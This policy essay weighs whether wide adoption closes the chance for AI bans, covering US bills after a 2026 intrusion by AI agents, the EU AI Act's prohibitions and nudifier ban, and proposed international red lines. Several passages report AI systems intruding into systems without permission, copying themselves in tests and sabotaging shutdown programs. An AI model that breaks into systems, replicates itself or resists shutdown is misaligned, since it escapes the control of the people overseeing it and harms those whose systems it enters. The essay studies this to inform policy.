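In September Congress had several AI bills before it. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government stop unsafe releases and override state AI laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of pending proposals, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), covers a varied set, of which only a handful are about agents. Two senators and a congresswoman have bills on liability for hacking by agents, and another bill would have a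 federal agency write security standards for organisations that use agents. A proposal by Senator Mark Warner would entrench agents further by giving verified ones a right of access to major online platforms.

The proposal that most resembles a ban in advance is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would bar the release of superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that far surpasses people, and pause advanced development until a new agency exists to oversee it. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured systems without permission. Agents have already entered secured systems without permission, and developers say agents are speeding up AI research. Depending on how the criteria combine, the bill might apply to models already on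 sale, although it is meant to ban something that does not yet exist.

The FRONTIER Act has better prospects. It would require audits and incident reports, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June, so the Hugging Face intrusion in July did not prompt it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it to leave stricter state laws in force, and that Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes.

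Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. These results are weak evidence of a mandate for red lines on agents, because many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills and the measures restrict buildings.

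States had acted earlier, with mixed results. In the spring, New York completed its RAISE Act, which puts safety and reporting duties on developers of the most advanced models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it in February. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill now that the public has heard of Hugging Face.

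The European Union already has a binding AI law, but lawmakers wrote it before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it does not necessarily treat agents as high-risk.

The table sorts the main measures by whether anyone can enforce them.

| Measure | When | Legal force | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | August and September 2026 | Voluntary | Temporary halt |
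| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised in September | Voluntary | Oversight |
| US and China incident channel and dialogue | Agreed in September | Voluntary | Exchange of information |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary | Audits and internal controls |
| US and China understanding on military AI | November | Voluntary, known from Bessent's account | Limit on use |
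| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Binding | Safety and reporting duties |
| US rule on Chinese firms renting restricted chips abroad | 16 November | Binding | Export control |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in June, under revision | Bill | Audits, reports and emergency suspension |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Bill | Ban |

The only outright ban on the list is still a bill. The two binding measures have little to do with the intrusion, because New York passed its law before it happened and the chip rule grew out of rivalry with China.

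### The case against limits

Trump made his argument most fully at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he called AI the greatest technological change since the industrial revolution and said he did not want to do anything that might destroy its potential. He accepted that it had some bad elements that needed careful handling, but he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain it and said the United States would not allow such rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call on the same day to keep the technology under human control. Trump later told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

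Bessent argues that slowing American laboratories would make the country less safe, because China's models are the source of AI-based attacks and the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. The Hugging Face intrusion fits poorly with this argument, because the agents were American.

Industry groups make a more practical case for one national law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association complained of state rules that contradict each other, such as laws that demand age checks while restricting the data needed to carry them out. He thinks the burden falls hardest on small firms and could drive some services out of certain states. This argument leaves open how strict a national law should be. Fiefia objects to a proposal to freeze state laws for three years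 in the meantime, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

None of them says that companies could not manage without agents. The trillions Trump mentions are mostly the value investors place on what AI may earn later, so the economic obstacle differs from the military one in Ukraine. Governments may resist a limit because so much money depends on a technology whose benefits to most firms are still small. This is close to Scharre's first reason for doubting a ban on autonomous weapons, that nobody gives up something promising on uncertain evidence. The economic obstacle could also shrink quickly if investors lost confidence, even if no company gave up its agents.

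### A reopened window or a set of promises

Those who think the incident revived the chance of a ban can point to how quickly the politics changed. In February the White House was writing letters to stop a state reporting law. By the end of September the president had signed a document on audits, the head of a leading AI company had called for a slower pace, and a bill to ban superintelligence was before Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, a campaigner for compulsory audits. She is more optimistic about federal law than she was a year ago, which she credits to an engaged public and pressure from state laws. In a poll AP helped conduct in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign to halt development of the most advanced models, modelled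 on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

On a sceptical reading, the companies and the two presidents can drop every commitment they made between July and December. The accord may reduce the pressure for a law, because opponents can say that something is being done. AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a bill should contain, and any law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Lau and colleagues add that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

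The sceptics are right about what has been achieved so far, but there is little evidence that adoption had been reducing the chance of a ban. Before July, business use of agents was growing among large firms and flat among small ones, and the main opponents of limits were the White House and parts of the industry, who cited China and investment. Those opponents remain, but the intrusion led more politicians and voters to support limits while agents were spreading.

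When the intrusion happened, no company had a legitimate business that depended on its agents breaking into strangers' systems, so a narrow ban on letting them do so would meet little commercial resistance. Deciding what developers must do to comply would be harder, since OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and about 700 of them attacked a company anyway. The ban would need to be backed by rules on testing and containment, which would fall on the developers who rely on agents most.

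## The European Union's bans on AI uses already on the market

A ban on hacking by agents would cost legitimate companies little, but the European Union has banned AI products that had paying customers, first in its AI Act of 2024 and again in an amending law of July 2026. The amending law is a useful test of whether mass use closes the chance for a ban, because lawmakers added a ban and postponed much broader duties in the same vote.

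### What Article 5 forbids

The AI Act sets few requirements for most AI systems and many for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 5, which took effect on 2 February 2025, bans some practices altogether. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, notes that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. Regulators could not impose those fines until August 2025. The law firm Freshfields points out that the bans apply to both the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it.

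In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum calls these practices the EU's "red lines", although most of the bans have conditions or exceptions.

| Practice | Use before lawmakers agreed the ban | What remains legal |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty | Hard to separate from ordinary advertising | Anything unlikely to cause significant harm |
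| Social scoring | Some public agencies scored people for fraud risk | Scoring with relevant data for a related purpose |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Some police forces had tried it | Predictions that do not rest solely on profiling |
| Untargeted scraping of face images | On sale | No exception |
| Emotion recognition at work and in schools | On sale | Medical and safety uses |
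| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from faces or bodies | Little known use | Some sorting of data by police |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Trials in several countries | Searches for missing people, serious suspects and imminent threats, with authorisation |

The Act bans employers in the EU from using software to read their workers' moods. It does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, such as autonomous weapons used by an EU country's army.

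### What companies were already selling

Face scraping is the clearest case of a ban on an existing business. The American company Clearview AI had copied billions of pictures from the internet and sold police forces access to a face search engine. AlgorithmWatch names Clearview and PimEyes, a face search service open to the public, as examples of services the ban covers. However, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France had each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, so the AI Act banned a practice that regulators already considered illegal.

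Emotion recognition also had customers, but some sellers had begun to drop it before the ban. HireVue, which sells video interview software, stopped analysing applicants' faces in 2021 after criticism. The ban is narrow. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions but may analyse its customers' voices for anger.

European governments had used systems that came close to social scoring, a practice often associated with China. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from unrelated data such as ethnic origin. The Dutch tax authority had used nationality in a risk model and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

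Lawmakers added bans on four AI uses that were already on the market, though none of the four businesses was large. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's original proposal did not ban emotion recognition, face databases, crime prediction for individuals or biometric categorisation, which infers traits such as religion from a person's body. Campaign groups played an important role in getting these bans added, according to the paper.

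The EU's AI Act was more lenient toward police forces than toward companies. According to Bouchagiar's *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque*, the European Parliament had wanted an unconditional ban on police use of software that infers emotions. The final Act classified such software as high-risk instead, with exceptions that help investigators. Bouchagiar thinks only a categorical ban would protect people, because a government can almost always claim that an investigation serves the public interest.

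### From the Grok scandal to a new ban

Programs that turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude, known as "nudifiers", had spread for years before the EU acted against them. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, recalls repeated scandals, including one in Spain in 2023 over fake nude pictures of girls. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", which would amend the AI Act to simplify the rules for businesses. The proposal did not mention nudifiers, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

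In early 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, undress people in photographs. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that they made thousands of nude images, some of minors, and that X had to block the function after an international outcry. In January the Commission opened an investigation into X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Ireland's data protection regulator also opened an inquiry.

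In March the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each added a ban to their version of the Omnibus. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*) and signed the law on 8 July (Radel-Cormann 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). The law entered into force on 27 July, and the ban took effect on 2 December. About six months passed between the scandal and the signing, whereas the original AI Act took more than three years.

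They were fast partly because a suitable bill was already under way. They also had a deadline, since the high-risk duties they wanted to postpone would otherwise have begun on 2 August. Lucky timing also helped the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because governments were already meeting about landmines.

The preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the ban by "the deployment and widespread use" of these systems since 2024. This contradicts the strong form of the claim that mass use closes the chance for a ban. Lawmakers had not foreseen the problem when they wrote Article 5, and they acted once millions of people could see it.

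### What the new ban covers

The law forbids AI systems that make realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It also forbids systems that make child sexual abuse material, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations.

A supplier breaks the law if its system is meant to make such material, or if the system predictably makes it because the supplier has not built in reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. Google can therefore go on selling an image generator as long as it has adequate filters. Developers may also build the underlying capability, as states may under the protocol on blinding lasers.

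Models that anyone can download are harder to control, because users can run them on their own computers and remove the filters. Köver reports that civil society groups warned that making the original developers liable for every misuse would cripple open research. Under the new rules, a person who removes the safeguards becomes responsible for the altered system.

The ban does not cover some of the pictures that prompted it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing a Politico report, mentions fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so a system that makes only bikini pictures would probably remain legal. The exclusion gave lawmakers a clear line but left a humiliating use of the technology alone.

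### How providers responded

Large companies had begun to adapt before the ban took effect. X blocked the function on Grok, and OpenAI and Google refuse requests to show a person naked. Köver notes that users can get around those refusals.

The specialised sites changed much less. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still open in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most of them seemed to rely on a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that the person in the picture has agreed. Under the law, sellers of such tools should collect consent reliably and be able to prove it, and a checkbox is hardly enough for that.

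Mantzarlis and his co-author, Benjamin Shultz, also tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist. None refused it because of its content, and six showed a nude version for free. The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, which protects only identifiable people, but it shows how hard proof will be, since a valid test needs a real person's photograph. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators test with pictures donated by volunteers or get full access to how the sites process images.

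These sites depend on larger firms that have more to lose. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the sites still used services from Cloudflare and Google, and saw advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them. The Commission used this dependence on the ban's first day by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

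### Who enforces the bans

National authorities enforce the bans against most companies, including the lesser-known offending sites, while the Commission's AI Office handles systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, the best-known offender. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed a regulator fifteen months after the deadline, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. The Commission's guidelines on the new ban were still a draft when the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

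Enforcement of the original bans has also been slow. In September 2026, 19 months after Article 5 took effect, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for forbidden practices, including in telemarketing, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, they covered the safety of general-purpose models, copyright and training data, none of which Article 5 deals with.

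### The duties the same law postponed

High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Their suppliers must manage risks, check training data, keep records and let people oversee the system. The Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

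The European Union attributed the delay to practical problems. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities. According to the law's preamble, starting on time would have raised costs too much, and the level of protection stays the same despite the delay.

A system on the market before the new dates is exempt from most of the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. Companies may keep selling new copies of the same model under the old rules. Existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, so a police force that buys emotion recognition software in 2027 could use it for about three years before the high-risk duties apply.

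Article 5 contains no such protection for existing products. Clearview could not have kept its database by arguing that it predated the ban, and the nudifier sites had four months to change or close. The EU was thus lenient toward existing uses when it imposed duties, but made almost no allowance for them when it banned something.

### Visible victims and few defenders

One explanation for much of this record is that lawmakers pass narrow bans on uses with visible victims and few defenders, but put off broad duties that thousands of businesses would have to meet. Nudifiers are the clearest example. In The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, spoke of a schoolgirl or a colleague who finds a fake nude of herself online. Hardly any politician would defend nudifiers in public. It is harder to picture who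 is harmed when a company lacks a risk management file.

But bans did not always require visible victims. People whose faces are scraped into a database usually never find out, and emotion recognition at work had caused no scandal on the scale of Grok. Lawmakers banned both practices anyway, after pressure from organised campaigners. The political influence of a practice's defenders seems to matter more. Companies selling emotion recognition had little influence and lost the workplace and classroom markets, while police forces kept access to much of the technology that lawmakers distrusted.

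The EU did not delay all of its broad duties. Help Net Security reports that rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to carry labels took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. These rules apply to some of the most widely used AI products in the world, and the Omnibus gave existing systems only four more months to add machine-readable marks. Labels are cheap to add, while the high-risk duties could require a company to rebuild a product, so cost may explain which duties were delayed better than the number of users does.

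The official explanation also has some merit. Standards were late, and a hiring company cannot easily prove that its data are good enough when nobody has defined "good enough". But the EU gave the lack of national authorities as a reason to delay the high-risk duties, which businesses found expensive, and still started the image ban on 2 December. Lawmakers cared about that ban and accepted that enforcement would be weak.

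Some of the bans also required little change because the practice was rare. No EU country had to give up a general social credit system, just as no army had to give up blinding lasers in 1995. Those bans are poor evidence that a legislature can remove an established technology. The bans on face scraping and nudifiers are better evidence, since both had customers, but even nudifiers were a small trade that mainstream companies did not want to defend. The EU has not yet banned an AI use that a large, respectable industry depends on.

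### A legislature with its own market

The EU can ban AI uses already on the market more easily than states negotiating a treaty can. No single government could have vetoed the Omnibus, because the Council decides such laws by a qualified majority, normally 55% of member states with 65% of the population. In the CCW, Russia alone can block a text. An EU law also binds any company that wants to sell to the EU's population of about 450 million, whether or not its home government agrees. Victims can complain to a regulator or go to court.

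Member states had no reason to fear that a rival would gain from their restraint, since France is no weaker if China allows nudifiers. The EU left military AI out of the Act and so avoided the rivalry that holds back a weapons ban. Its experience is therefore a better guide to red lines on consumer products than to a weapons ban.

A legislature can also amend its bans. The Act requires the Commission to keep the list in Article 5 under review, and lawmakers added to it less than two years after the Act entered into force. The CCW, by contrast, has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 without adding a protocol on them. But the EU has also amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, and a future Parliament could weaken the bans as quickly as this one extended them.

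The EU struggles to enforce its rules against companies that don't need its market. About five-sixths of visits to the ten nudifier sites in October came from outside the EU, so their owners could lose every European user and stay in business. The same difficulty had arisen earlier with Clearview. When the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024, the authority complained that earlier European fines had not changed Clearview's behaviour.

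## Proposed international AI red lines: which concern things already in use

In September 2025 campaigners asked governments worldwide to agree by the end of 2026 on bans much like the EU's. Their examples range from surveillance that police already carry out to machines that nobody is known to have built. If use prevents a ban, governments should find it hardest to agree to ban the uses that are already common.

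### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree on red lines and have them operating, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, had signed the call for red lines by its launch, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research made today's AI possible, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several senior Chinese scientists. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google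 DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and the heads of state who did had all left office.

The idea was already familiar to scientists. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 at which Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao called for limits on AI development. Transformer reports that a statement from that year proposed bans on specific behaviours, such as AI copying itself or deliberately doing badly in tests. The Global Call included no specific lines, which probably made it easier to sign. Its organisers offer examples on their website but say the campaign endorses none of them.

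The Call's signatories told governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". On the same website, the organisers write more cautiously that waiting "could mean less room, both technically and politically". This is the weak form of the claim that use closes the chance for a ban. Technical room shrinks when a ban can no longer undo what people have built, and political room shrinks when too few governments are willing to agree. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly warned that the chance to ensure responsible deployment of AI agents "may soon close".

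### Where governments stand in December 2026

The organisers had suggested several ways to reach an agreement. Governments could endorse a few red lines at an AI summit in India in February 2026. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could describe lines that are clear and verifiable, and the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance could turn them into a list in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing governments would prepare for treaty talks.

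Events have mostly gone differently. In their later account of progress, the organisers mention a workshop held during the India summit but no endorsement of red lines there. The panel has 40 members serving in a personal capacity, and the panel may describe evidence but not prescribe policy. The United Nations (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's first short brief, published on 21 September, was about the Hugging Face intrusion, not red lines.

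A declaration that 22 countries adopted in New York on the same day comes closest to the joint statement the organisers wanted. Finland and Norway led the effort, and the Finnish president's website published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, and raised the idea of an international institution to set and verify standards. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like it to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The countries also want compulsory testing before release. The declaration doesn't open treaty talks. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek article that relays Politico's report, the countries also didn't ask for a pause or a slowdown, and neither the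 United States nor China took part.

Two weeks earlier, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had explicitly asked governments for AI red lines and for independent checks on AI safety (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026)). In the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Joris de Mooij reports that 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, and that on 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. At that meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

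Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, recalls that during earlier UN negotiations some developing countries suspected "safety" was a way of denying them the technology, much as some see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She now sees more agreement on managing risks. That change came while AI was spreading quickly, so wider use has not made these governments less interested in limits.

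On 24 November, António Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A day earlier, he had called for an international framework at an AI safety summit that the UN held with Barbados (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). He was still asking for these basic elements five weeks before the Call's deadline, which governments will almost certainly miss. His own target is late 2027, after he leaves office (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)).

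American opposition probably explains more of this failure than existing use does. Transformer predicted at the launch that this opposition would prevent much progress, citing the complaint about "burdensome regulations" in international efforts in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The overall deadlock is therefore weak evidence about whether mass use closes the chance for a ban. The individual red lines are better evidence because they concern things at very different stages of use.

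### Nuclear launch

President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders know, no government lets AI launch nuclear weapons, which makes this the only proposed red line that the two leading AI powers agreed on before anyone had crossed it. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could reportedly pass on launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership. It used no AI, and by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act before the orders went out.

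Neither leader gave up anything by agreeing, since a machine that could launch missiles would take the decision away from them. Similarly, governments that banned blinding lasers gave up a weapon few officers wanted. Both promises were possible because they came early, but they were probably easy to make because there was little demand for the weapons.

The promise is also limited. It appeared in each government's summary of the meeting, without inspectors or a signed treaty. The organisers of the Call say the two countries have already agreed to the principle of a ban covering launch authority and "critical command-and-control decisions", but the leaders spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. A president may have a few minutes to decide whether a warning of incoming missiles is real, and software that assesses the warning could shape that decision without making it. Armed forces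 have a much stronger reason to want this kind of AI, so governments will find it harder to give up.

If a country handed launch decisions to software, it could take them back quickly, because it would control the few places where the software ran. But a rival could not confirm the change from outside.

### Autonomous weapons, surveillance and AI that passes as human

The organisers' example for autonomous weapons would prohibit killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control and clear human accountability. Drones that choose human targets are still rare at the front, though the parts they need are common. Armies that face heavy jamming would lose most from a ban. According to the Los Angeles Times, Pope Leo XIV is among those urging limits before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. In Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations*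 (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says such weapons are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or even make. An army could remove the targeting software from its drones but could not prove to a rival that it had done so.

In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that says nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. China was among them, though two years earlier Human Rights Watch had shown how a police app in Xinjiang flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and has given notice to leave at the end of 2026. In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the Pentagon's lawful freedom to analyse data about Americans was one of the two points at issue.

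Widespread use of surveillance did not prevent an agreement on it, but the agreement had little visible effect on that use. It was easy to adopt because it was not binding. Police forces, security services and their suppliers would lose from a binding ban. Surveillance is technically reversible, because they could switch off cameras and delete databases, but the government that would have to enforce the ban is often the main user. The EU's exceptions for police show a milder form of the same difficulty.

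AI that passes as human is also in use. In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had people chat with a person and an AI model at the same time and decide which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. In early 2024, criminals used AI to impersonate the colleagues of an employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong on a video call, after which he paid out about $25 million.

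The organisers would ban only systems that hide that they are AI, so ordinary labelled chatbots could stay. This would be a small burden for honest companies, and the EU has required chatbots to identify themselves since August. A ban would hurt some sellers of advertising or companionship, as well as fraudsters, who will not obey it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a contribution to the OECD's AI policy website, describes a stricter version, under which developers would have to build systems that never claim to be human, whatever the user asks. That would restrict role-play and language practice that many people now enjoy, so existing use has made this version harder to adopt.

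### Hacking agents and weapons of mass destruction

The organisers would forbid the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure such as power grids. People already use AI for attacks, though mostly on other targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. AI companies have also caused intrusions by accident. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The proposed ban would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI had not released them.

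A ban on uncontrolled release would barely affect leading companies, since OpenAI, for example, already restricts the hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra. Intelligence services would have more to lose from a ban on all offensive agents. A developer can withdraw access to a model while it runs only on the developer's own computers, but not once people can download it.

The campaign cites companies' safety policies as evidence that red lines already operate. It quotes OpenAI's rule to halt development of a model with critical hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The rule slowed OpenAI's work on Astra but did not prevent its release. A company can meet such a condition and continue development, whereas a red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefits.

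On public evidence, AI help with weapons of mass destruction is still something researchers test for. The organisers note that in 2025 Anthropic rated its newest models as medium risk for biological misuse and OpenAI rated its own as high risk. They also cite a March 2026 report in which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began to list ways people could misuse AI.

AI help with chemical and biological weapons is hard to separate from ordinary science. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, described reversing the settings of software that normally avoids toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that might be as deadly. The researchers made none of them. A ban that affected only weapons work would harm no legitimate users, but in practice models would refuse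 more questions from chemists and biologists. Companies can tighten the filters on models they host, but not on models that people run themselves.

### Self-replication, self-improvement and shutdown

The organisers propose banning systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University tested whether two freely downloadable models, from Meta and Alibaba, could copy themselves. They ran the models in software that let them use a computer, removed the usual barriers and told them to replicate. Meta's model produced a working separate copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The researchers concluded that AI had crossed the red line of self-replication.

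Their conclusion was too strong. The models only had to copy a file and start a program, on a machine that already held everything they needed. A dangerous system would have to obtain computers elsewhere, pay for them and keep running while people tried to stop it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested those steps in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 65 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and steal model files from poorly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last.

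Both tests used models that newer ones have long surpassed. The organisers cite forecasts collected for a 2024 Google DeepMind study, in which the median forecast was that AI would be able to spread across the internet in 2027. dpa-AFX reported that the agents in the July intrusion gained unauthorised internet and administrator access, but did not mention them copying the model to outside computers. A ban on self-replication would therefore still come before its use. The ban would burden hardly anyone much, though developers would need an exception for testing.

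Self-improvement is harder to classify because companies already use AI to improve AI, but with people in charge. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude now leads part of the company's AI research under human supervision. No developer has announced a model that improves itself without human approval.

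The proposed ban therefore depends on what counts as permission. A manager who approves a three-month training run designed by agents has given explicit permission, but may not understand what the agents changed. Air-defence crews were also formally in control while software made decisions they could not follow. As agents do more of the research, the rule could protect less even if developers comply with it. The leading companies would lose most from a strict reading, and each would want its competitors to accept it too. If they stopped using the agents, they would still know any methods the agents had found.

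The organisers also want to prohibit systems that people cannot switch off immediately after losing control of them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. In one such test, published by Palisade Research in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs despite being told to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction.

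These were artificial settings, and the researchers could always turn the computer off. OpenAI also stopped its agents in July. But the United Nations panel warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping one incident gave no assurance about more capable agents. Not all of its findings suggest that machines protect themselves, since some of the agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group, according to dpa-AFX.

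A ban on AI systems that cannot be stopped would apply to a large existing business if governments read it broadly, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Z.ai, which signed the Call, publishes models this way. Most supporters probably mean a system that resists its operator, which has so far been seen only in laboratories.

### The lines compared

| Proposed line | State in December 2026 | Who would lose most | Could use be reversed? |
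|---|---|---|---|
| AI launching nuclear weapons | Absent, as far as outsiders know | Hardly anyone | Yes, but rivals could not check |
| Autonomous weapons that kill people | Rare use at the front | Armies that face jamming | Partly, because software is easy to hide |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | In use | Police, security services and suppliers | Technically yes, but the state is often the user |
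| AI that hides that it is AI | In use | Fraudsters, some sellers | Yes for companies, hardly for criminals |
| Offensive cyber agents | In limited use, and involved in accidents during testing | Intelligence services | Only while developers control access |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Tested | Scientists who meet more refusals | Only while developers control access |
| Self-replication | Tested | Hardly anyone | Probably not, once a capable model has spread |
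| Self-improvement without approval | Common with approval, not publicly known without it | Leading AI developers | Agents yes, the methods they find no |
| Systems that cannot be shut down | Seen in laboratory tests | Publishers of downloadable models, on a broad reading | No |

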